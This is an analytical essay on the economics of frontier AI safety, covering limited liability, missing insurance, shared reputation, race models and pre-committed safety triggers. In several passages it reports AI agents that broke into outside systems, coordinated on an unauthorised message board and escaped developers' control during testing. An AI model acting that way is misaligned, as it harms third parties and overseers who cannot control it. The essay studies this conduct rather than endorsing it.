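A company is "judgment-proof" to the extent that it could cause more harm than it could pay for. A court can order a company with $1 billion to pay $10 billion, but the victims will get at most $1 billion. The company therefore has reason to take only as much care as it would if the harm were $1 billion. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

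The owners of a frontier developer now have a great deal to lose. Anthropic's shares were worth well over $1 trillion when they began trading, more than ten times the cash and short-term investments that thezvi found in its prospectus. The value of the shares limits what owners can lose, and so how much care they have reason to take. The cash and short-term investments are a better guide to what victims could collect, because a disaster might destroy much of the company's value as a business. Victims might also have to compete with creditors, including the suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars.

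The formula from the first section shows how much the limit could matter. Suppose a failure would cost society $5 trillion and the company is worth $1.5 trillion. As before, the starting risk is 10 per cent and k is 0.5 per $1 billion. The level of spending that is best for society would be about $11.0 billion, which would leave a risk of 0.04 per cent. A company that expected to lose its full value, but no more, would spend $8.6 billion and leave a risk of 0.13 per cent. If it also believed it had only a one-in-five chance of having to pay, it would spend $5.4 billion and leave a risk of 0.67 per cent.

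In this example, doubt about liability multiplies the remaining risk by five, while the company's limited wealth multiplies it by about three. Rising share prices have probably made the largest developers better able to pay damages, but they don't make harm easier to trace. The example leaves out lost customers, which would hurt a developer even if no one sued. It also shows that the incentive to prevent a disaster stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's worth, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would spend no more to prevent a $50 trillion disaster than a $5 trillion one.

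### Missing insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that can inspect its customers charges careful ones less, so each safety improvement saves the company money every year. CSIS cites American fire codes, which insurers helped create and still reinforce through their premiums.

Frontier developers have little of this insurance cover. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that both companies were considering paying large claims with investors' money. Anthropic was already using its own resources towards a settlement in what CSIS identifies as a copyright case. The settlement was $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

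According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might be too large for any one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. Anthropic also said it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all. Insurers' behaviour supports the warning. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies exist, but the largest pay only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

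Insurers can pay large claims because their customers' losses usually happen independently. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect claims of about $100 million and will almost never need more than $150 million. But if all 10,000 rely on one AI model, and a fault in it would hit them all at once, the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion. Expected claims are the same in both cases, but an insurer with $200 million in reserve would be safe in the first and ruined by the fault in the second.

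Insurers also have trouble assessing the risks they would cover. In 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. It found that AI failed three outright, including those concerning the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to learn what the customer knows.

An uninsured developer still has a reason to be careful, because it pays its own claims. Full cover from an insurer that never inspects would weaken that reason. More insurance would improve resilience only if insurers could tell good containment from bad and set premiums accordingly. It would also help victims whose losses exceeded the developer's wealth.

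A judgment-proof company may not want full insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Low demand could explain some of the gap in cover, but the evidence points mainly to a shortage of supply. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers do not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide frontier models.

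OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive sets money aside for claims, but the risk stays with the parent company unless the captive passes some of it to an outside insurer. Losses that the developer and its insurers don't cover fall on the businesses that use the models, and then on small firms and consumers without insurance.

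### Shared reputation and interdependent security

An accident at one AI developer may also damage the reputations of rivals that did nothing wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could harm its business through damage to the industry's reputation, public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If Anthropic is right, other developers will bear some of the reputational damage from one developer's failure, and their own care cannot fully protect them.

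Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of situation in 2003 and called it "interdependent security". One of their examples was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also accepts bags from another airline. If the other airline doesn't check for bombs, the first airline's screening is worth less, because it may pay for screening and still lose a plane.

The same reasoning applies to two AI developers, A and B. Each can pay $3.5 billion for strong containment. Without it, a developer has a 40 per cent chance of a scandal that costs it $10 billion in lost business. It also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a backlash that costs the other developer $10 billion. A developer can lose this business only once, and the risks are independent. The table gives each developer's expected cost, including containment. All the numbers are invented.

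| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects itself** | A: $3.5bn; B: $3.5bn | A: $5.5bn; B: $4.0bn |
| **A does not** | A: $4.0bn; B: $5.5bn | A: $5.2bn; B: $5.2bn |

Protecting itself lowers A's expected cost from $4.0 billion to $3.5 billion if B does the same, but raises it from $5.2 billion to $5.5 billion if B does not. Both developers are better off when both protect themselves, but each has reason to do so only if it expects the other to. A credible promise by one developer to protect itself could therefore be enough to get both to do so.

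Promises are not enough if containment costs $4.5 billion, because each developer saves money by going without it, whatever the other does. Yet if neither pays for it, each has an expected cost of $5.2 billion, which is more than containment would have cost them. Counting harm to the public, which these figures leave out, would strengthen the case for protection in both examples.

The result depends on the assumption that a developer can lose the business only once. If a second scandal did as much damage as the first, A's own containment would save it $4.0 billion whatever B did. B's carelessness would still harm A, but it would no longer reduce the value of A's protection. Customers might also leave B for A after a scandal because A was safer, in which case B's carelessness would make A's protection more valuable.

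Little evidence shows which of these effects is stronger. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter of the Hugging Face intrusion, so there was no obvious rush of customers from OpenAI to its safety-minded rival. Customers may have blamed the whole industry, especially since Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own systems had hacked three organisations. Or they may have cared more about which model worked best.

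The intrusion also shows a more direct interdependence. OpenAI says its agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform, and launched later attacks from it. Hugging Face could choose how well to protect its own systems, but not how well OpenAI contained its agents or others protected their applications.

### Safety knowledge that rivals can use

OpenAI's disclosure of its role in the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs, which is how it found those three intrusions. Anthropic paid for the review but got the warning for free, while OpenAI bore the embarrassment.

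OpenAI later gave its rivals more detailed help. It reported that the test behind the incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI concluded that agents with no acceptable way to give up had turned to increasingly risky methods. Any developer can now check its own tests for impossible tasks and give its agents a way to give up, without first suffering an incident.

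However, disclosing failures can harm a developer. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on incidents the company itself reported to investigators. According to SGGP, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 occasions on which it allegedly lost control of agents. Delangue asked for a complete record of the agents' activity in July so that researchers everywhere could study it. Jacobs notes that such a record would probably expose how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened, and could lead people to expect the same from other companies. OpenAI would bear the legal and commercial risks of openness, while most of the benefits would go to others.

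Shared reputation has the opposite effect. In the table, once A has protected itself, it saves $2 billion if B does the same. A would therefore gain by giving B its containment methods for free. This suggests that developers may spend too little on producing safety knowledge but still be willing to share what they have. They will be less willing to share research that also improves their products, such as better ways of making a model follow instructions.

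### Wouldn't the owners lose too?

One objection is that the people who run frontier AI companies would also suffer if their AI caused a global catastrophe. They would lose their companies, their fortunes and perhaps their lives. They also stand to gain a great deal if AI goes well. On this view, self-interest already gives them good reason to be careful, and they may be developing AI rapidly simply because they think the danger is small.

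Each owner counts only a small share of the loss. Suppose that a precaution costs a company $1 billion and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 100,000. If we value eight billion lives at only $1 million each, the precaution is worth $80 billion to society. A founder who owns 2 per cent of the company bears $20 million of the cost. The precaution is in the founder's own interest only if he or she values survival, family and fortune at more than $2 trillion.

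A company with tens of millions of small owners might have good reason to take a precaution that its founder would reject. If the precaution costs $1 billion, someone who owns one twenty-millionth of the company through a pension fund pays $50 towards it. If it also lowers that person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and they value staying alive at $10 million, the reduction is worth $100 to them. But small owners rarely make such decisions. Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes, and a fund manager whose pay depends on returns has more reason to care about the $1 billion than about the small reduction in risk.

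A founder may also care about other people, which would be a good reason, separate from self-interest, to spend more. That reason could weaken if the founder believed that a rival would take the same risk anyway. Self-interest also does not help much when a founder wrongly believes that the danger is negligible.

The objection is much stronger for medium-sized failures, which a company would survive. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for all of a $20 billion accident, but for at most a tenth of a $15 trillion one. The risk to its share price may give it an even stronger incentive to prevent accidents. If news of an accident lowered the price by 5 per cent, the owners would lose $75 billion, which could be far more than the harm to outsiders. OpenAI's response to the July intrusion fits this pattern, since it delayed training and spent more on monitoring after an incident that did limited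 damage to Hugging Face. But like the companies in the older studies of computer security, it raised its spending sharply only after the breach.

Investors and customers can react only to failures they hear about. A company can therefore protect its share price by preventing accidents or by keeping them secret, and secrecy is often cheaper.

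## How does competition change the choice between speed and safety?

Even without rivals, a developer that counts only its own losses takes more risk than is best for society. Competition can make this worse, because a developer that hurries is more likely to win something that would otherwise go to a rival. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since some developer would win it anyway.

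### A toy contest

Suppose that N identical firms race to build a powerful AI system. Each chooses a speed s between 0 and 1, and its chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all the firms' speeds. Hurrying makes a system less safe, so the winner's system fails with probability s, the speed the winner chose. If it works, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing, but if it fails, everyone is left with nothing.

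A firm that chooses s while its rivals' speeds add up to R can expect to receive

s(1 − s)/(s + R)

Now suppose that all the firms run at the same speed and one of them considers going 1 per cent faster. Its chance of winning rises by (N − 1)/N per cent, which is less than 1 per cent because its own speed is part of the total. The chance that its system works falls by s/(1 − s) per cent. The firm has no reason to change speed when these are equal, so

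s/(1 − s) = (N − 1)/N, which gives s = (N − 1)/(2N − 1)

With two firms, s is one third, so the risk of failure is 33 per cent. The risk rises to 40 per cent with three firms and 44 per cent with five, and it approaches 50 per cent as more firms join.

The firms would all do better if they all went slowly. If two firms both went very slowly, each would have an even chance of winning with a system that almost certainly works, for an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with only 0.33 in the race. But a firm that goes very slowly while its rival moves fast will almost certainly lose.

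In the contest model, a firm loses nothing by waiting, so a firm without rivals would choose a speed close to zero. In reality, delay postpones revenue and whatever good the system would do, so even that firm would accept some risk. The model therefore overstates how much of the risk comes from competition. But it also leaves out the harm a failure would do to people outside the race.

### The first race models

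The toy contest is similar to, but simpler than, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each of n teams draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so when μ is large, capability affects who wins more than safety does.

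The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster).

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The same cut makes the project more likely to fail in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Balancing the gain against the loss gives

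s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both make the race more dangerous.

The more surprising finding is that knowledge can raise the risk too. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
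| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it needs to take just enough risk that the runner-up has no reason to compete by taking even more. The larger its lead over the runner-up, the safer it can be, ranging from almost no safety with a tiny lead to complete safety with a long one.

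One exception is that when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. Another is that adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

The result about knowledge also depends on the rule that the highest score wins, however narrow the margin. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax this rule so that a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. Teams then compete less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. In their model, making every team's capability public is more dangerous than keeping it private only when a small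 lead almost settles the race.

Frontier developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they know a good deal about their rivals' position. The lead has also passed from one developer to another within months, which suggests that a small advantage does not yet do much to decide the outcome. If so, developers' knowledge of one another is probably less dangerous than the 2013 model implies.

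Askell and colleagues describe the same problem without equations. They believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but each is afraid of being careful alone. This makes safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation and each has a reason not to cooperate. The prospects are better, they argue, if:

- developers trust one another;
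- all of them gain a lot when all are careful;
- a careful developer loses little when others are careless;
- a careless developer gains little when others are careful;
- all of them lose a lot when all are careless.

The toy contest meets the last condition only weakly. A firm in a two-way race loses a third of what it could have had, which is not enough to make it cooperate.

Askell and colleagues also warn that the advantage of being first may not exist in AI. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and by then it may know what the regulations will be. The race may also have no finish line, with developers competing only to stay ahead. A developer with a long lead would then have less reason to give up safety for speed, much like the strongest team in the 2013 model.

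### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that hope to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, which raises the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe.

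The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win, as Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

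In a hypothetical example, two firms are already racing to build AGI, and a third is deciding whether to join them. There is a 60 per cent chance that AGI is worth $1 trillion to the winner and a 40 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe, which the third firm's owners count as a loss of $3 trillion. For them, the expected value of AGI is minus $0.6 trillion, even if their firm wins.

If the third firm stays out, it still faces an expected loss of $1.2 trillion from the catastrophe. If it joins, its one-in-three chance of winning adds an expected gain of $0.2 trillion, which reduces its expected loss to $1.0 trillion. It therefore joins, although its owners would much prefer that nobody raced.

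The argument depends on how much danger the third firm adds. If joining raised the chance of a catastrophe from 40 to more than 46 per cent, the firm would do better to stay out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the risk term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they choose a time to deploy. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not deter any of them.

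The same is true of the third firm if its decision leaves the 40 per cent unchanged. It would join even if its owners counted the catastrophe as a $30 trillion loss. But if joining raised the risk by even one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $0.3 trillion, which is more than the firm stood to gain. A developer that says it must race because others will do so anyway is therefore assuming that its own work adds almost nothing to the danger. That is hard to believe of a frontier company, because its progress pushes the others to go faster.

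Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. This also happens in the toy contest. If one of two firms could bind itself in advance, its best choice would be a speed of 28 per cent instead of 33. Its rival's best reply would be 32 per cent, and the risk would fall from 33 to 30 per cent. Both firms would expect to earn more, although the committing firm would gain only about 1 per cent.

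On this view, even a purely selfish company might sincerely want regulation while it races, because a limit on every firm reduces the pressure on each. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how much it cares about the public.

The result about fragmentation assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. In practice, a new developer usually brings its own investors and computing power, which increases the industry's resources as well as the number of competitors.

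### Releasing too early and too late

A race to AGI has a single prize, but developers also compete to release ordinary products every few months. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose between releasing at once and testing for a period first, as the single developer did in their earlier case. If one firm releases early, its rival also learns whether the product is safe, whereas test results stay private.

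As before, k is the market share that an early firm with a safe product keeps once its rival arrives. The risks of the two products may be related, because developers use similar methods. The correlation ρ runs from 0 (the risks are independent) to 1 (the products are both safe or both unsafe).

Suppose that testing would reveal every danger. An early release then teaches the firms nothing that they could not have learned from a test. Let u be the probability that a product is unsafe. If both periods count equally, the gain from getting ahead of the rival is

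(1 − u)(1 − u + ρu)(k − ½)

in multiples of one period's profit. The first two factors together are the probability that both products are safe. An early firm benefits from its lead only in that case, because otherwise there is no rival in the second period to take customers from it.

In a simple example, a product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. It earns $10 billion a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and a disaster would cost that firm $45 billion. If the firm releases the product untested, it loses an average of $1 billion in the first period (80 per cent of $10 billion, minus 20 per cent of $45 billion). If two firms both release early, they split the market and lose an average of $0.5 billion each. They would earn the most in total if both waited, but the table shows what they do instead.

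| Early firm's later market share (k) | Gain from getting ahead, unrelated risks | Gain from getting ahead, identical risks | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.32bn | $0.40bn | Both wait |
| 60% | $0.64bn | $0.80bn | Both wait or both release early, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 65% | $0.96bn | $1.20bn | As above if the risks are unrelated; both release early if they are identical |
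| 70% | $1.28bn | $1.60bn | Both release early |

When the gain is above $1 billion, each firm releases early whatever the other does. When it is between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait could prevent such a race, because neither firm wants to be the only one to release early. Similar technology makes a race more likely, because the two products are then more often safe at the same time.

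In this example, the firms release dangerous products even though they have a perfect test. Better testing therefore won't stop a race if developers don't wait for the results.

Firms can also wait too long when tests are unreliable and the products are alike. Suppose the two products carry identical risks, a disaster costs $60 billion, tests find 70 per cent of dangers, and an early firm keeps 55 per cent of the market. If at least one firm releases early, the two can expect a total of $4.0 billion over both periods, because the release shows whether both products are safe. If both wait, they can expect only $1.9 billion. But a firm that releases first alone expects just $0.4 billion, while the one that follows expects $3.6 billion. Each firm expects about $0.9 billion if both wait, which is more than it would make by going first alone, so both wait.

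Waiting is a mistake here only when judged by the firms' profits. If a disaster would do far more harm to the public than to the firms, the public may be better off when nobody goes first. Choi and colleagues find that this is true for very harmful disasters, as long as the second period does not count for too much more than the first.

Anthropic's review of its own tests after the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that developers face related risks and learn from each other's failures. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures both happened during testing, so neither company had to release a product for the other to learn.

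Choi and colleagues also derive a condition on liability. A single developer chooses the best time for society if what it must pay for a disaster is

L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to customers for each dollar of the developer's profit. If customers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay a quarter of the harm. For a $400 billion disaster, it should pay $100 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would be too slow, because it would ignore the benefit to its customers.

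Competition makes this harder because each firm would still want to get ahead of the other, even if the right liability gave them a shared interest in the best timing. To remove that temptation, the first-mover advantage would have to be smaller or the firms' technologies less similar, and governments have few ways to bring about either. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be necessary.

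### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up the most dangerous stage of development. The stage begins with an AI that can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. In his main scenario, three racing developers complete it in 18 months. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it would take 69 months.

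Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent (Gan examines the choice of that share in a separate paper), and the rest serves customers. A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it exists, and training a stronger one adds further danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Delay therefore means more months of exposure to existing models, but the labs know more about safety by the time they reach the most dangerous steps.

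A catastrophe at any one lab destroys everything that all the labs have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize, which makes up half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one in three if all three are level.

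Gan then calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard for a lab to accept it. Let r be the monthly cost of receiving profits later, N the number of labs, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ the strength of the advantage from arriving a month earlier. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind another, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least r.

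A lab that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the hazard, 1/N of the total. Besides r, the delay costs it κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds of winning the prize. Multiplying by N gives the reduction that a racing lab requires:

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

With r at 0.25 per cent, N at 3, κ at 7.5 per cent and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3 per cent a month, or 33 times what the common rule requires. Racing labs will not delay further, even though another month's delay by all of them would lower the chance of a catastrophe by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, they would keep delaying until another month lowered that chance by only about a quarter of a point.

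The table gives the results for the main scenario. The figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share he reports.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the dangerous stage | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
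| The prize no longer depends on speed, but each counts only its share of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Gan divides this difference between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, the part of the hazard that each lab imposes on the others and ignores. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the difference. If he removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

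The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much risk for any given advantage, including a better chance of winning the prize.

#### What one lab's restraint achieves

If one lab cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the improvement if all three followed the rule. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same share of the possible improvement. If one lab limits itself to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three did so.

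The two other labs slow down a little because they now have a better chance of the prize, and so more to lose from a catastrophe. But for a small change in one lab's speed, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the basic value that each lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs. This is always true for two labs, but with three the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four more than eight times. When the prize is smaller, the others speed up, because their better position makes it more worthwhile to compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful view of commitment may therefore fit a race between two developers better than one among four.

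#### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says his inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 per cent research share is his own assumption. That share does not look high, since Anthropic devotes about two thirds of its computing budget to training, research and internal use.

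He did not measure the strength of the contest, κ, either. He chose the value that would make racing labs spend 50 per cent on capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces do not. A developer that thought the danger was small would also spend heavily on capabilities, and this method would wrongly attribute that spending to the contest.

The result depends on how likely a catastrophe is at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains an average of 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, and the hazard externality explains more. Below about 12 per cent, the wish for earlier profits and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the 50 per cent share without the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He thinks the figure for a full-speed race should be higher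 than these general estimates, but someone who accepts them has little reason to blame the contest.

Another assumption is that time makes development safer. In the main scenario, a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong exposure, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

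The 69 months are also not the best pace for society, because the common rule maximises the labs' own payoffs. Those payoffs leave out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers lose by waiting for better models. The labs in this model also cannot change speed in response to what they see their rivals doing, a possibility that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines.

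### Where the models disagree

In most of the models, more competitors mean more danger, but the reason differs. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed. Gan instead gives every new lab its own computing power but keeps the industry's total hazard at a given research share the same, so each lab accounts for a smaller part of the hazard and has less reason to be careful. In his model, two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four or five labs, the share rises to 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 per cent.

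If every new lab adds its own hazard instead, each has as much reason as before to worry about the hazard it creates. Competitive pressure is greatest with three labs and weaker with more, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value. Individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

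These results give some support to mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013. But a merger removes only the part of the problem that competition causes. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, a single developer may still release a product too early if it pays for too little of the harm. A company without rivals could also charge its customers more.

The models differ more sharply on resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase risk in a small industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.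 The researchers also see merit in a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

In Gan's model, more safety research reduces risk but also encourages labs to go faster. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs take computing power away from customers and increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to 4 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits in September 2026 but set no limit on speed. In his model, such audits can reduce the risk but do not slow the race.

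The two models disagree because they assume that developers give up different things for speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that spends more on speed has less to spend on safety. In Gan's model, labs can gain speed by serving fewer customers, without cutting safety research. Real developers can do either, and they can also raise more capital, so it is uncertain which result applies to them.

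Openness has the most confusing effects, partly because the word can mean different things. Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that know how far their rivals have got, and find that this knowledge can make teams in a close race more reckless. Gan considers labs that publish their findings. If every lab immediately published everything about capabilities, nobody could get ahead and the contest would end. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each would take the whole hazard into account when deciding how fast to go. The labs would then voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

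In practice, developers are much less open than this. They publish late and keep some research private, so they regain a lead. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish. Gan mainly considers the hazard of losing control over AI, so his result excludes the harm that criminals could do with published methods or models.

Partial openness could even lead developers to release their systems earlier. In the model of Choi and colleagues, similar technology encourages early release as long as being first still brings an advantage. Sharing general methods while keeping the newest advances secret would make developers' systems more alike but preserve that advantage, which complete openness would remove.

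## Why do developers resist triggers fixed in advance?

Competing developers would often do better if each could bind itself to be careful. A developer can try to do this with a codified trigger, a condition written in advance, such as a test result, that obliges it to add safeguards, delay or stop. Frontier developers publish such conditions in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. They write these policies themselves and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to stop, which it withdrew in February 2026.

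### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, the test result that requires action, what that action is, and who decides whether the developer has reached that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes a complete trigger for AI that automates research.

| Part | Anthropic's trigger for automated research |
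|---|---|
| Capability | AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams (for now, Anthropic tests only for research on AI itself) |
| Test | Anthropic's own estimate of what its models could do in place of its staff, and of how fast AI is improving |
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
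| Action | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal red-teaming, and published risk reports with outside review |
| Who decides | Anthropic; its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk assessment |

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two ordinary years would. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. A year of doubled progress would bring a gain of about 81 times, or nine times nine.

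None of the actions in the table requires Anthropic to stop training a model or to hold one back. Anthropic lists stricter measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry. They include security against attackers backed by the most capable states, and controls that even a developer's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A trigger can therefore have a fairly precise threshold and still require little sacrifice from a developer that reaches it.

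### Why the promise gets more expensive

A promise to pause brings most of its benefits early, when it helps a company recruit cautious researchers and reassure customers and lawmakers. Any losses come later, usually when the company has just built its most capable model, which is probably also its most valuable.

The cost also grows with the company. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to Eastern Eye, or a little under $0.4 billion a month. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $5.6 billion a month, nearly fifteen times as much. Pausing work on new models would not stop the sale of existing ones, but a long pause would now put much more business at risk, so a manager who would gladly have signed the promise in 2023 might refuse today.

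Unreliable tests add to the cost of a fixed trigger. In an invented example, 2 per cent of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. The test will flag 11.6 per cent of all models, and about 85 per cent of these alarms will be false. Each alarm leads to a delay that costs the developer $10 billion, during which it can fix any real danger. Releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer $50 billion and society as a whole $500 billion.

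A rule that requires a delay after every alarm would cost the developer an average of $1.16 billion per model and save it $0.9 billion, so a self-interested developer would reject it. The rule would save society $9 billion. Even if customers lost another $3 for every dollar the delay cost the developer, the total cost would be $4.6 billion, so the rule would still benefit society.

Letting the developer decide after each alarm does not help in this example. After an alarm, the chance of danger is about 16 per cent, so the developer expects a release to cost it $7.8 billion. Waiting costs $10 billion, so the developer releases the model every time.

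Suppose a developer could run a second test after each alarm, and that this test costs $1 billion, clears nine out of ten false alarms and misses no real danger. The rule would then cost the developer about $0.4 billion per model, less than the $0.9 billion it saves, so even a selfish company would accept it. Developers' resistance to triggers therefore depends partly on how good their tests are.

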